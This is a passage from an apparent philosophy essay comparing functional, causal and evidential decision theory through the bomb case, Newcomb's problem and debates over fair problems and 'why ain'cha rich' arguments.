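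MacAskill also argues that the standard is a bad one and that FDT agents don't even do well by it. Suppose you are choosing between an avocado and a hummus sandwich. You used to think you preferred avocado, but you have now tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. According to MacAskill, avocado has the higher expected utility by your prior, yet you should obviously choose hummus.

Demski answers that the best policy according to the prior is to take whichever sandwich you turn out to like. To see why, suppose that before tasting you thought there was a 70% chance you would prefer avocado, and that the sandwich you prefer is worth 10 and the other 4.

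| Policy | Prior expected utility |
|---|---|
| Take avocado whatever you learn | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 |
| Take hummus whatever you learn | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 |
| Take the one you turn out to prefer | 10 |

In his objection, MacAskill compares only the first two policies. If we also include policies that respond to the tasting, the prior favours hummus for someone who has found that she prefers it. An FDT agent reasons the same way, because her observations determine which output of her procedure she is choosing.

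The reply succeeds, and it also helps explain why the starting point matters for the bomb and not for the sandwich. Write π for a policy, *o* for an observation and *u* for utility. The prior expected utility of π is

Σ P(*o* | π) × E(*u* | π, *o*),

where the sum runs over everything the agent might observe. Your policy for choosing sandwiches doesn't affect what you find when you taste them. And once you know that you prefer hummus, your enjoyment depends only on what you then eat, and not on what you would have eaten if you had preferred avocado. So each term of the sum depends on a single act, and you can choose the best act for each observation separately. Doing that is the same as waiting until you have tasted both sandwiches and then maximising expected utility.

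These are the two conditions of act-based fairness. In any problem that meets them, the policy that is best at the outset is also best after each observation the agent might actually make, so it doesn't matter where the problem starts. The full bomb problem fails the condition that an agent's policy must not affect what she sees. The probability of seeing a lit bomb is *e* for an agent who would take Left and 1 − *e* for one who would take Right. The best policy can therefore include an act that is worse once she sees the bomb.

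Demski adds that the bomb case can be set out without exotic reasoning about mathematical functions, using the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which an agent chooses between options whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. If we list only the present state, in which there is a bomb, we leave the predictor out of the problem, and taking Right comes out best. If we instead list the states "the forecast is correct" and "the forecast is mistaken", with their prior probabilities, the options are policies, and the best policy is to take Left on seeing a bomb.

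Scoring by the prior also has drawbacks. It leads an FDT agent to take Left even when she is almost certain that the predictor is a fraud, provided she thought fraud unlikely enough before she looked.

The answer also depends on whom the agent cares about, as Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory (UDT), pointed out in a comment on MacAskill's post. Suppose the predictor's simulation is conscious and also sees a bomb, so that an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is, she can reason that her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation, because the simulation ends once she has chosen. But if she is real, taking Left will burn her to death. She therefore takes Right. An agent who follows UDT can't be selfish in this way, because she has to value whole histories of the world, without marking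 any person in them as "me".

Another commenter replied that before opening her eyes, even this selfish agent would want to bind herself to take Left. Dai agreed, but imagined her answering that she had not bound herself and that taking Right was now rational for her. Dai wasn't sure how to reply unless such selfish values are mistaken in some way.

### Judging each situation on its own

Schwarz proposes the opposite standard to Demski's. In a comment from January 2019, he grants that purely selfish FDT agents often do better than purely selfish CDT agents on average across a population, but he doesn't think this is the right test. He would rather compare how well the theories do in many different problems, "no matter how these problems came about". Selfish CDT agents generally do better by that measure. Schwarz adds that he can't prove his test is more adequate.

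On this standard we give every agent the same situation and compare what they get, even if some of them would almost never have been in it. The transparent boxes show how far apart the two standards can be. Send 100 agents of each kind through the problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time:

| What they see | FDT agents | CDT agents |
|---|---|---|
| Box B full | 99 agents get $1,000,000 each | 1 agent gets $1,001,000 |
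| Box B empty | 1 agent gets $1,000 | 99 agents get $1,000 each |
| Total | $99,001,000 | $1,100,000 |

The CDT agents do better than the FDT agents when box B is full and equally well when it is empty. Yet the FDT agents leave with 90 times as much money in total, because far more of them find box B full. Demski would judge the theories by these totals, while Schwarz would compare the agents separately for a full box and an empty one, regardless of how many agents face each.

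Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent to get the most utility over its lifetime should consider which situations its dispositions will lead it into. But he regards that as a different question from which choice is rational. In a 2020 comment, he writes that the circumstances leading up to a situation are generally irrelevant to which choice is right in it. He knows that functional decision theorists disagree, but finds no convincing argument for their view in the paper or in the replies to his post.

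His standard has an advantage for someone who has to act. The agent at the bomb can't join the agents who find Left empty, so a large total for that group doesn't help her. But his standard is hardly a test when the agent knows exactly what each act will bring. CDT agents then always choose the act with the highest payoff, so no other agent can do better in the same situation. Their success at the lit bomb follows from how we score it. UDT agents likewise succeed when we score by prior expected utility, because UDT is the rule of choosing the policy that scores highest by that measure.

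### Why a good policy can look irrational

In a July 2026 defence of a "pragmatic" FDT, Armstrong explains why theories of this kind look irrational in unlikely branches. Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of predictor. One predicts what the agent will do in a situation she will actually face and acts on the prediction out of her sight, as in Newcomb's original problem. The other predicts what she *would* do in a situation that may never arise. The predictors in the bomb case, the transparent boxes and Parfit's hitchhiker are of the second kind, and Armstrong argues that they turn a decision problem into a game.

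In the ultimatum game, for instance, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who is known to reject low offers tends to get better ones. If she gets a low offer anyway, rejecting it costs her money, and someone who saw only that decision would think her foolish.

Armstrong retells the bomb case as a ransomware attack. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. An attack leaves him worse off if the company refuses, so he attacks only companies that he expects to pay. He almost never attacks a company with a policy of refusing. If he misjudges such a company and attacks, it refuses and loses its data, which Armstrong regards as a drawback that comes with the policy. The retelling adds only one thing to MacAskill's story, a reason for the predictor to leave refusers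 alone.

This explains why FDT's advice looks worst when we see only the branch in which the policy fails. It doesn't show that following the advice in that branch is rational, and Armstrong doesn't think the word "rational" settles the matter. Not all game theorists would side with the refuser, either. They commonly require each move to be the best one from the point the player has reached, and refusing after the attack doesn't meet that requirement.

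The question of where to start also arises for pragmatic FDT. An agent who follows it works out what a CDT agent would do and treats that as the default. She then looks for processes in the world that match her own decision-making, such as a simulation of her. For each match, she finds the policy that would be best if the match is real, then calculates that policy's expected utility, allowing for the chance that the match isn't real. She departs from the default only if she expects to gain by it.

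In the bomb case, let *q* be the probability that the predictor's model matches her. If it doesn't, the bomb is there whatever she decides, and a policy of taking Left kills her. Ignoring the predictor's tiny error rate, that policy costs (1 − *q*) × *D* on average, compared with $100 for the default of taking Right. If *D* is $10 million, she needs to be more than 99.999% sure of the match to depart from the default. She might well be that sure before she looks into the box. But the bomb is strong evidence that the predictor has no good model of an agent who would take Left, so if she estimates *q* after seeing it, she will probably take Right. Armstrong's steps don't specify which estimate she should use.

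Philosophers were arguing about plans and later temptations long before FDT. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou examines arguments that a rational agent can be resolute, sticking to a plan even when it conflicts with her present preferences. Some of these arguments rest on the idea that it can be rational not to reconsider a decision. That idea is hard to apply to someone who has just seen a bomb, because she has a very strong reason to reconsider. Other arguments distinguish between judging an action directly and judging a way of deliberating. On this view, it can be rational to act on a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads to a choice the agent doesn't prefer. FDT's defenders need something like this second argument to get from the claim that taking Left is the better policy in the full problem to the claim that the agent should take Left now.

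Schmied suggests giving up that claim and keeping the behaviour. Decision theory would cover which choices are rational, and a separate "commitment theory" would cover how to make our future selves act irrationally when that is to our advantage. Schmied recommends making one general commitment, as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. Someone who has made this commitment takes Left at the bomb out of loyalty to her past self, and can still admit that Right is the rational choice. Schmied writes that it is an empirical question whether anybody could keep such a commitment when her life is at stake.

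The proposal lets us accept both calculations, using one to decide what to commit to and the other to judge what is rational at the bomb. But it depends on the agent having committed before the prediction. Schmied thinks this is rarely a problem for people, since nobody has yet predicted them accurately enough for the timing to matter, but in the bomb case the predictor has. If the agent first hears of the idea of committing after the predictor has died, her commitment can't cause the predictor to leave Left empty. She also knows that she will never face another predicted choice in which it might help her.

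## Comparing only agents who had the same opportunities

Functional decision theorists judge a decision theory by what its followers end up with. Supporters of EDT have used the same argument against CDT since the 1970s. Causal decision theorists answer that the comparison is fair only between agents who had the same opportunities. By that standard, agents who see the bomb never do better by taking Left, however accurate the predictor is.

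### Why two-boxers aren't rich

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers leave with far more money on average than two-boxers, and everyone can foresee this. Proponents of the "why ain'cha rich?" argument conclude that one-boxing must be the rational choice. The name comes from a taunt that Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, reports hearing from one-boxers: if two-boxers are so smart, why aren't they rich?

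Lewis, a two-boxer, replied that two-boxers could not have chosen the million, because their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, and that the predictor had reserved the money for irrational people. He was following Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who argued in 1978 that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich by rewarding them. James Joyce defended the same reply in 1999.

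Schwarz compares the one-boxers' argument to bad travel advice. Everyone who flies first class is rich, and most people in economy are comparatively poor, but nobody should buy a first-class ticket to become rich.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), gives an example closer to Newcomb's problem. An observer looks at the agent's eyes the day before the choice and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they are blue. Blue-eyed Blue takes one box every month, and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue grows rich despite passing up another $1,000 each month, while Green stays poor with no way to do better. Wells thinks that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are rich for the same reason as Blue, which is that their opaque box keeps having $1,000,000 in it.

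For a causal decision theorist, comparing agents' wealth is fair only when they face the same box contents. Two-boxers are $1,000 richer whether box B is full or empty. One-boxers are richer overall only because they find the box full more often.

Lewis did not think this reply would convince anyone, and he called the dispute a standoff. He tried to construct a reverse case, in which a predictor leaves a million if he forecasts the choice EDT advises against. But once the agent knows about this policy, making that choice is excellent news, so EDT recommends it, which contradicts the description of the case. The same contradiction arises if we replace EDT with FDT, because FDT recommends a choice that reliably brings a million when the predictor forecasts it.

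In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) challenges the claim that two-boxers never had a chance at the money. He starts from a type of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced into the debate about free will. A neurosurgeon called Black puts a chip in Jones's brain. If the chip detects the pattern of activity that always comes before a decision to vote for McCain, Black makes Jones vote for Obama instead. Jones votes for Obama of his own accord, so Black never intervenes. Many philosophers say that Jones still had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

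Ahmed then replaces the votes with money. Pressing button O pays Jones $1,000 and pressing button M pays nothing. But if the chip detects the pattern that always comes before a choice of M, Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra $1,000,000. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M is one-boxing. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. He could have pressed M, but he had no opportunity to press M without getting the million, for the same reason that he had no opportunity to vote for McCain. So he had an opportunity to get the million. A causal decision theorist can avoid this conclusion only by denying that Black takes away any opportunity in the voting case.

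### A game in which everyone has the same chances

Wells accepts wealth as evidence about rationality when all agents have the same opportunities, and he constructs a problem of that kind in which EDT agents do worse than CDT agents.

A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent has to accept the box, but she can choose to take it for free or to pay $3,000 for it. Paying gains her nothing, so this would be an easy choice if there were no predictor. But after the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay for the box and then sets a light:

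- If the box contains the check and the forecast is "free", the light is on.
- If the box contains the invoice and the forecast is "pay", the light is off.
- Otherwise, the predictor tosses another coin to set the light.

The agent will see the light before she chooses, unless she pays a $2,000 fee to avoid seeing it. With a perfect predictor, an EDT agent expects these results:

| When she chooses | Paying $3,000 for the box | Taking it for free |
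|---|---|---|
| After seeing the light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| After seeing the light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Without seeing the light | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

If the light is on and the EDT agent pays for the box, it must contain the check, which leaves her with $3,000. If she takes the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it contains the invoice. So paying looks better to her, as it does when the light is off. She knows that she would reason this way after seeing the light, so she pays $2,000 not to see it. She then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 a month on average.

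A CDT agent looks at the light and, whatever it shows, takes the box for free, because the contents don't depend on her choice. She gains $1,000 a month. Both agents find the check half the time, so worse opportunities don't explain the EDT agent's losses.

An FDT agent does as well as the CDT agent. Her decision procedure may affect the forecast and therefore the light, but it doesn't affect the coin toss that determined the box's contents. Paying for the box costs her $3,000 under any policy, so she never pays. Wells's case therefore counts against EDT but not FDT.

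A defender of EDT might say that EDT agents lose money here only because they can't commit in advance to taking the box for free. Wells answers that CDT agents can't commit in advance either, so this can't explain why only EDT agents lose money.

In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a case that supports the same conclusion. A coin toss has settled whether John's captors will torture him, and a red light is evidence that they will. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round, whichever way the coin landed. His captors erase his memory between rounds, so he can't tell which round he is in. Paying makes the red light weaker evidence of torture, so EDT agents pay. CDT and FDT agents don't pay, because paying can't change how the coin landed.

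### Disputes about the game

Ahmed replies to Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He finds four possible decision problems in Wells's example and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in all of them. He also offers a case where CDT agents have the same opportunities as EDT agents but end up worse off.

Weatherson (2024) explains in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that Ahmed thinks Wells's comparison is unfair because the EDT and CDT agents have different evidence about what will happen. Before the light comes into view, the EDT agent knows that she will follow EDT later, and the CDT agent knows that she will follow CDT. Weatherson points out that the agents' evidence also differs in Newcomb's problem, where an EDT agent expects a full box and a CDT agent expects an empty one. If this difference makes Wells's comparison unfair, it also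 undermines the argument one-boxers use against CDT.

Weatherson adds a game that avoids the complaint. A player sees a coin toss and says "Up" or "Down". A demon hears what she says but can't see the coin, and tries to guess how it landed. The demon has already predicted, almost perfectly, what she would say for each side of the coin. Her payoffs are:

| Coin | She says | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
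|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Every theory recommends Up after heads. After tails, an EDT player says Down. The demon will have predicted this and will correctly guess tails, so she gets 44. If she said Up, the demon would probably have expected Up for both sides and would guess at random, so she would average 34. Over many games, the EDT player averages 42.

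A version of CDT developed by J. Dmitri Gallow recommends Up after tails too. The demon then learns nothing from hearing "Up" and guesses at random, so the player averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

But this success is partly luck. Suppose we replace the 400 with a smaller prize, *x*. Saying Up every time now averages (108 + *x*) / 4, which is less than 42 if *x* is below 60. Followers of Gallow's theory still say Up after tails, and EDT players still say Down, because neither group can win *x* once the coin has landed tails. Weatherson concludes that which theory's followers end up richer depends on a number that affects neither theory's advice at the point where they disagree.

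An FDT player who chooses among policies does consider that number. After tails, she says Up if *x* is above 60 and Down if it is below, so she always gets the higher average. She can use the wealth argument more consistently than an EDT player can, since on her theory she should choose whichever policy makes her richer. But what she says then depends on a prize she can no longer win. Weatherson leaves open whether defenders of theories like this, including Levinstein and Soares's version of FDT, may appeal to wealth. He thinks there are separate arguments against these theories, especially in cases where a reliable predictor is known to have made a mistake.

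### The bomb and the empty box

Suppose we compare only agents in the bomb case who face the same box contents. Among those who see a lit bomb, agents who take Right lose $100 and agents who take Left burn to death. Among those who see an empty Left box, everyone can take it for free, including those who would have taken Right if they had seen a bomb. Once we hold the contents fixed, a disposition to take Left on seeing a bomb never benefits an agent.

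Yet in the population as a whole, agents with that disposition nearly always save $100. The milder version of the case, with a $1,000 fine in place of the bomb and a predictor who errs 5% of the time, shows how both comparisons can be right. Take 100 agents of each kind:

| What they find in Left | Would take Left despite a fine | Would take Right to avoid a fine |
|---|---|---|
| A fine | 5 agents lose $1,000 each | 95 agents lose $100 each |
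| Nothing | 95 agents lose nothing | 5 agents lose nothing |
| Total loss | $5,000 | $9,500 |

The agents in the right-hand column do better when there is a fine and equally well when there isn't, but they lose almost twice as much in total because they face a fine 19 times as often.

Ahmed's argument about Jones doesn't help an agent who is looking at a bomb. The argument relies on a chip that never errs, so Jones can't press M without getting the million. In the bomb case, nothing prevents the agent from taking Left and burning, which would mean the predictor had erred.

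EDT agents take one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem, but they take Right when they see the bomb. As a group they nearly always lose $100, while FDT agents nearly always lose nothing. An FDT agent can therefore ask an EDT agent why she isn't rich. A defender of EDT who used that question against two-boxers needs a reason to reject it here.

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow gives the usual reason in a dialogue between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Chloe reminds Erica of an earlier game with transparent boxes, in which a contestant, Fred, saw a million in one box and left the $1,000 in the other. Erica had found the first box empty. She agrees that Fred chose badly, although he ended up much richer than she did. She says the comparison is unfair because she and Fred had different evidence and so did not face the same choice. Erica and Chloe did have the same evidence in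 Newcomb's problem, so Erica thinks she may still taunt Chloe.

That gives three standards, which lead to different winners:

| Whom we compare | Newcomb's problem | Bomb case |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who enters the problem | One-boxers do better | Agents who would take Left do better |
| Agents with the same evidence | One-boxers do better | Agents who take Right do better at the bomb |
| Agents with the same box contents | Two-boxers do better | Agents who take Right do better at the bomb |

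FDT agents win both problems by the top standard, EDT agents by the middle one and CDT agents by the bottom one. Erica's restriction isn't arbitrary, since people with different information often should choose differently. But the restriction ignores any money an agent gains or loses by affecting what she will see, which makes the wealth argument much weaker than the taunt suggests.

EDT agents care about that money before they look. Wells describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can look into the opaque box for free or pay not to. An EDT agent knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and that the predictor has probably foreseen this. If the predictor is 90% reliable, she expects to get $101,000 if she looks and $900,000 if she doesn't, so she would pay up to $799,000 to keep the box closed.

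Wells notes that an agent who looked and still took only the opaque box would do better than the EDT agent, but calls the theory that recommends this "insane" and attributes its success to golden opportunities. An FDT agent does part of what the theory recommends, since she leaves the $1,000 when she sees the million.

### Opportunities that depend on the policy

A functional decision theorist can accept that we shouldn't praise or blame agents for circumstances they don't control, but she disagrees with Wells about which circumstances those are. Wells counts a circumstance as outside an agent's control if it doesn't depend *causally* on the agent's present act, and the contents of the boxes don't.

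Isaacs and Levinstein show that the formal difference between CDT and FDT is small. Both kinds of agent can use the same equation for expected utility, holding fixed whatever is "upstream" of the choice and letting everything "downstream" vary. The forecast is upstream of the agent's physical act but downstream of her decision procedure's output, so only the CDT agent holds it fixed.

On this view, an agent's policy helps to determine which opportunities she gets, so comparing only agents who had the same opportunities leaves out part of the policy's effect. In the case with the fine, it leaves out all of the benefit, which is that being willing to pay the $1,000 means 90 in every 100 agents find nothing instead of a fine. Comparing only people who found a fine is like comparing two vaccines only among patients who caught the disease. A vaccine that prevented nearly every infection would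 look bad if the few remaining infections were severe.

Wells doesn't answer this with the example of the blue-eyed agent, because an FDT agent would take both boxes there, as she does in Levinstein and Soares's eye-colour case. Wells also imagines that Newcomb's predictor scans for some neural property that one-boxers usually have. An FDT agent takes one box only if the predictor learns from that scan how her decision procedure works.

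Opportunities are also hard to equalise without changing the predictor. Suppose both kinds of agent find a fine 50 times in 100. The agents who would take Left then lose $50,000, and the others lose $5,000. But a predictor who leaves a fine for half of each kind is wrong about half of them, and she is supposed to be wrong about only one in 20.

In Gallow's dialogue, Erica finds a similar problem in a game with a black door and a white door. A predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind the door she doesn't expect the contestant to open. Contestants who always open the black door average $20, but they would have averaged $80 if they had opened the white door and the money had stayed where it was. Contestants who always open the white door would likewise have averaged $80 by opening the black one. If we hold the contents fixed, both choices look irrational.

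Chloe eventually stops trying to equalise opportunities and judges an agent by the wealth she *creates*, which is how much more she gets than she would have got from the other act with the same box contents. Two-boxing creates $1,000, and one-boxing destroys $1,000. When there is a lit bomb in Left, taking Right creates $9,999,900 if burning to death is as bad as losing $10 million. An agent who would take Right creates this amount almost every time she plays, although she also loses $100 almost every time. An FDT agent who takes an empty Left box creates only $100, because she was never in danger. Wealth creation measures how well each agent handled her situation, but it does not count avoiding a dangerous situation in her favour.

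Causal decision theorists can agree that a *disposition* to take Left brings better opportunities, because the disposition existed before the forecast and helped cause it. They deny that this makes it rational to take Left now. Parfit (2001) makes the same distinction against David Gauthier, who held that it is rational to keep promises at our own expense because being trustworthy is good for us. Parfit answers that it can be rational to give ourselves a disposition and still irrational to act on it.

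The disagreement about control is most direct in Gallow's 2019 draft of the dialogue. Erica says that she makes her own opportunities by deciding to one-box. Chloe replies that the predictor could have made all the forecasts before the first round, so nothing Erica does in that round can change how often she will find a million. Erica concedes that she isn't literally making the opportunities. A functional decision theorist wouldn't concede this, because all the forecasts depend on the same decision procedure, which gives the same output in every round.

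This answer is easier to give in Newcomb's problem than in the bomb case. An FDT agent facing a closed box can say that the forecast almost certainly matches whatever she decides. In the bomb case, she can see the bomb, so she knows that the forecast won't match if she takes Left. Her policy of taking Left gets her an empty Left box in nearly every case, but she can see that this time the box contains a bomb.

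## Whether the fairness restriction begs the question

An argument begs the question if people would accept one of its premises only because they already accepted its conclusion. MacAskill, Schwarz and Bentham's Bulldog all make this complaint about the performance argument, though at different steps. Yudkowsky and Soares don't set the steps out, but the argument needs something like these premises:

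1. There is a class of fair problems, in which agents' results are evidence of how well they choose.
2. The right measure of success in a fair problem is the average utility agents get, counted from before anyone predicts what they will do.
3. By that measure, FDT agents do at least as well as followers of any rival theory in every fair problem, and better in some.
4. The theory whose followers score best by that measure is the correct theory of rational choice.

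Yudkowsky and Soares conclude only that FDT may be correct, so they offer evidence rather than proof. But evidence can also beg the question if it counts as evidence only for people who are already convinced.

### The class of problems

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill complains that nobody can define the class of fair problems or explain why it is interesting. The policy-based definition does define it, by requiring that any two algorithms with the same policy have the same chances of each payoff. The class is also interesting for a reason that has nothing to do with FDT. If two agents would do the same thing whatever they saw, and one still gets more on average, their choices can't explain the difference. We can't use such a problem to judge who chooses well, so supporters of any theory can agree to leave it out.

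Schwarz objects to the phrase "depends on" in Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of fairness. If the phrase means evidential dependence, EDT agents will often do better than FDT agents, and supporters of EDT will say this is the right standard. If it means what would happen if the agent chose differently, causal decision theorists will call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is in box B, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can just about see a reading on which FDT agents do better in the long run in many fair problems, but he considers it "very special and peculiar" and "tailored to FDT".

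We can apply the policy-based definition without choosing between these readings. An experimenter could give Newcomb's problem to a thousand agents who run one algorithm, then to a thousand who run another algorithm with the same policy, and compare the two groups' winnings. She doesn't need to know what would have been in any agent's box if that agent had chosen differently. Causal decision theorists can accept her results, since they agree that the predictor examines agents in advance and fills the boxes accordingly.

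The class doesn't favour FDT, either, and somebody who wanted to guarantee that FDT wins wouldn't have chosen this class. It contains Newcomb's problem and the full bomb problem, where FDT agents do well, but also the truncated bomb problem, the copy game and Schwarz's Procreation, where they do badly.

We can call a problem fair without deciding what anyone should do in it. A causal decision theorist who distrusts the word "policy" can therefore accept the policy-based definition and still think that the agent at the lit bomb is choosing an act, and that what the agent would have done with an empty box is irrelevant. The definition also covers every problem that is fair in the act-based sense, so the problems it adds give FDT agents more chances to lose as well as to win.

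Bentham's Bulldog calls Newcomb's problem itself unfair. A commenter under *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that it is unfair because the predictor punishes people for picking the most useful option. Usefulness is a causal notion, the commenter says, so the predictor is punishing them for choosing by causal expected utility.

We can check this by adding a $2,000 fee for taking box A. Taking it would then lose a CDT agent $1,000 overall, so she takes only box B. The predictor foresees this and, by the same rule as before, gives her the million. Causal reasoning now makes the CDT agent rich, so the predictor can't have been punishing her for it. If the commenter insists that a problem is unfair whenever it penalises the causally most useful act, that builds CDT into the definition, and supporters of FDT could then complain that it was tailored to CDT.

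The restriction begs the question if defenders of FDT call a problem unfair simply because FDT agents lose it. Something like this happens in an online exchange about Procreation. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* argues that the miserable FDT parents could have done better by following CDT. Heighn, who defends FDT, had answered that following CDT wasn't an option, since the only question was whether to have a child, and that the problem is unfair to FDT.

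Procreation meets the policy-based definition of fairness, so Heighn needs some other reason to call it unfair. The remark about options doesn't provide one. If it is unfair to compare an FDT parent with a CDT parent because the FDT parent couldn't have switched theories, it is equally unfair to compare a CDT agent with an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the CDT agent could have done better by taking one box, but the FDT parent could likewise have done better by staying childless.

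### The measure of success

MacAskill thinks that claiming FDT is superior in the classic cases begs the question, because supporters of each theory believe their own recommendation has the highest expected utility. They disagree about how to understand "expected utility". Yudkowsky and Soares quote a similar remark by the causal decision theorist James Joyce, who sees the theories as "disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated".

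The table shows which choice comes out best on each understanding:

| What the agent asks about each choice | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Lit bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would I expect on learning that I had made it? (EDT) | One box | Don't smoke | Right |
| What would it cause? (CDT) | Both boxes | Smoke | Right |
| What would follow if my procedure had this output? (FDT) | One box | Smoke | Left |

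FDT, CDT and EDT each come out best when judged by their own standards. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that it is empty to say FDT gets the most utility, because a supporter of CDT can say that CDT gets the most utility causally, and a supporter of EDT can say that EDT gets the most evidentially.

But we can also have agents face a problem and measure how much they end up with, which doesn't require any theory's definition of expected utility. Suppose half of all people have the smoking lesion, whichever theory they follow. Then half of the followers of each theory will get cancer. FDT and CDT agents smoke and average $501,000, while EDT agents refrain and average $500,000.

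Bentham's Bulldog claims instead that EDT agents end up healthier than other people because fewer of them smoke. This confuses comparing smokers with non-smokers and comparing EDT agents with everyone else. Suppose that, in the general population, 90% of people with the lesion smoke and 10% of people without it do. Smokers then average $109,000 and non-smokers $892,000, because most smokers have the lesion. But adopting EDT doesn't remove anybody's lesion, so EDT agents get cancer as often as everyone else and also give up the $1,000 pleasure of smoking.

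Defenders of FDT have to count by theory rather than by act, because counting by act would also work against FDT in other problems. For example, the predictor in *When to take one box, when to take two* relies on statistical patterns and doesn't simulate anybody. People who take one box leave richer on average than people who take both, but an FDT agent takes both if the patterns don't depend on her decision procedure.

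MacAskill sees this as a weakness. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor could do better than chance just by asking people where they come from. FDT agents would then take both boxes, although the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Counting by theory at least gives them the reply that an FDT agent's choice doesn't change her nationality, so she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

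Counting winnings by theory favours smoking, as CDT does, and one-boxing with a predictor who models the agent, as EDT does, so it isn't just FDT's own measure. But the result in the bomb case depends on when we start counting. FDT agents almost always save $100 if we start before the forecast, whereas they all burn if we start at the lit bomb. Premise 2 requires the earlier start. A causal decision theorist has no reason to judge a choice made at the bomb that way, because she thinks we should judge it by what the agent can still affect. The definition of fairness doesn't settle this disagreement.

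MacAskill finds that Yudkowsky and Soares aren't consistent about the measure. Sometimes they consider what agents who follow FDT get, and sometimes what an agent would get on average if she faced the same problem repeatedly. Elsewhere they write about utility "in expectation" without saying when the expectation is calculated, or about what the agent would get in possible worlds other than her own. MacAskill thinks they most often mean the utility an agent would get over her whole life by following the theory.

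MacAskill argues that if that is the measure, none of CDT, EDT and FDT wins. Checkmate determines who has won a game of chess, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play worse than one who followed rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, nobody could do the calculations for any of the three theories at every moment, and MacAskill is glad that he follows rough heuristics instead.

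The restriction to fair problems excludes this objection, but only by giving up the lifetime measure. If thinking takes time and time costs money, two algorithms with the same policy can get different payoffs because one is slower, so the problem is unfair. Such problems are very common in real life. Performance in fair problems can therefore show at most who chooses well when time spent thinking doesn't affect the payoff, not which theory would give somebody the best life.

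Demski's measure, prior expected utility, is more exact. It also makes premise 3 true almost by definition for UDT agents. The performance argument then depends almost entirely on the claims that this is the right measure and that the theory that scores highest on it is the correct one.

### "It rewards irrationality"

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves accuse causal decision theorists of begging the question when they say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that explanation only when there is separate evidence that a theory is flawed, and they think the smoking lesion provides such evidence against EDT.

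This is a good reply to someone who relies only on Newcomb's problem. It also gives critics a reason to look for a counterexample to FDT, like the smoking lesion case against EDT, and the bomb case is an attempt at one. If we agree that taking Left is irrational, we have separate evidence that FDT is flawed, and a causal decision theorist can discount FDT's success in Newcomb's problem without begging the question.

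Schwarz suggests looking for support that doesn't depend on anybody's winnings. Decision theorists have proved "representation theorems", which show that an agent whose preferences meet certain basic conditions must be maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can use the theorem Joyce proved for CDT. Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem assumes that when an agent supposes she performs an act, she becomes certain that she performs it. But when an FDT agent holding a blackmail letter supposes that her procedure outputs "refuse", she concludes that she would probably never have received a letter, and so would have had nothing to refuse.

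She might avoid this difficulty by choosing among policies, because she can have a policy of refusing even if no letter comes. But this wouldn't answer another of Schwarz's objections, that an FDT agent has to suppose a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have, while staying certain of the arithmetic that rules this out. Her probabilities then violate the ordinary laws of probability, which Joyce's theorem requires them to obey.

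### Useful dispositions and rational acts

Even if FDT agents score best by the right measure, we need premise 4 to conclude that they choose rationally. Bentham's Bulldog rejects premise 4 because a disposition can be useful even if the acts it leads to are irrational.

In an example from Bentham's Bulldog, everyone in the world is in a deep sleep, and a predictor who is 99.9% accurate will wake you only if he predicts that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. You wake up, and thirty years pass. Suppose your life after waking is worth 100 units to you and losing the leg would reduce that value by 30. A policy of cutting is worth 0.999 × 70 = 69.93, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. An FDT agent therefore cuts off her leg. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is crazy, because she is already awake and nothing she does to her leg can make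 it more likely that she was woken.

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) uses similar cases against David Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is good for us. Two people live on a desert island and can read each other's intentions. One tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb, and the other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. According to Gauthier's early view, it is rational for the second to keep the coconut and die.

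Gauthier at first accepted this, but later held that we needn't stick to a disposition once we know it has failed to make our lives better. Defenders of FDT can't revise their view in the same way in the bomb case. An agent who would abandon her policy on seeing a bomb doesn't have a policy of taking Left on seeing a bomb. The predictor will foresee this and put a bomb in Left.

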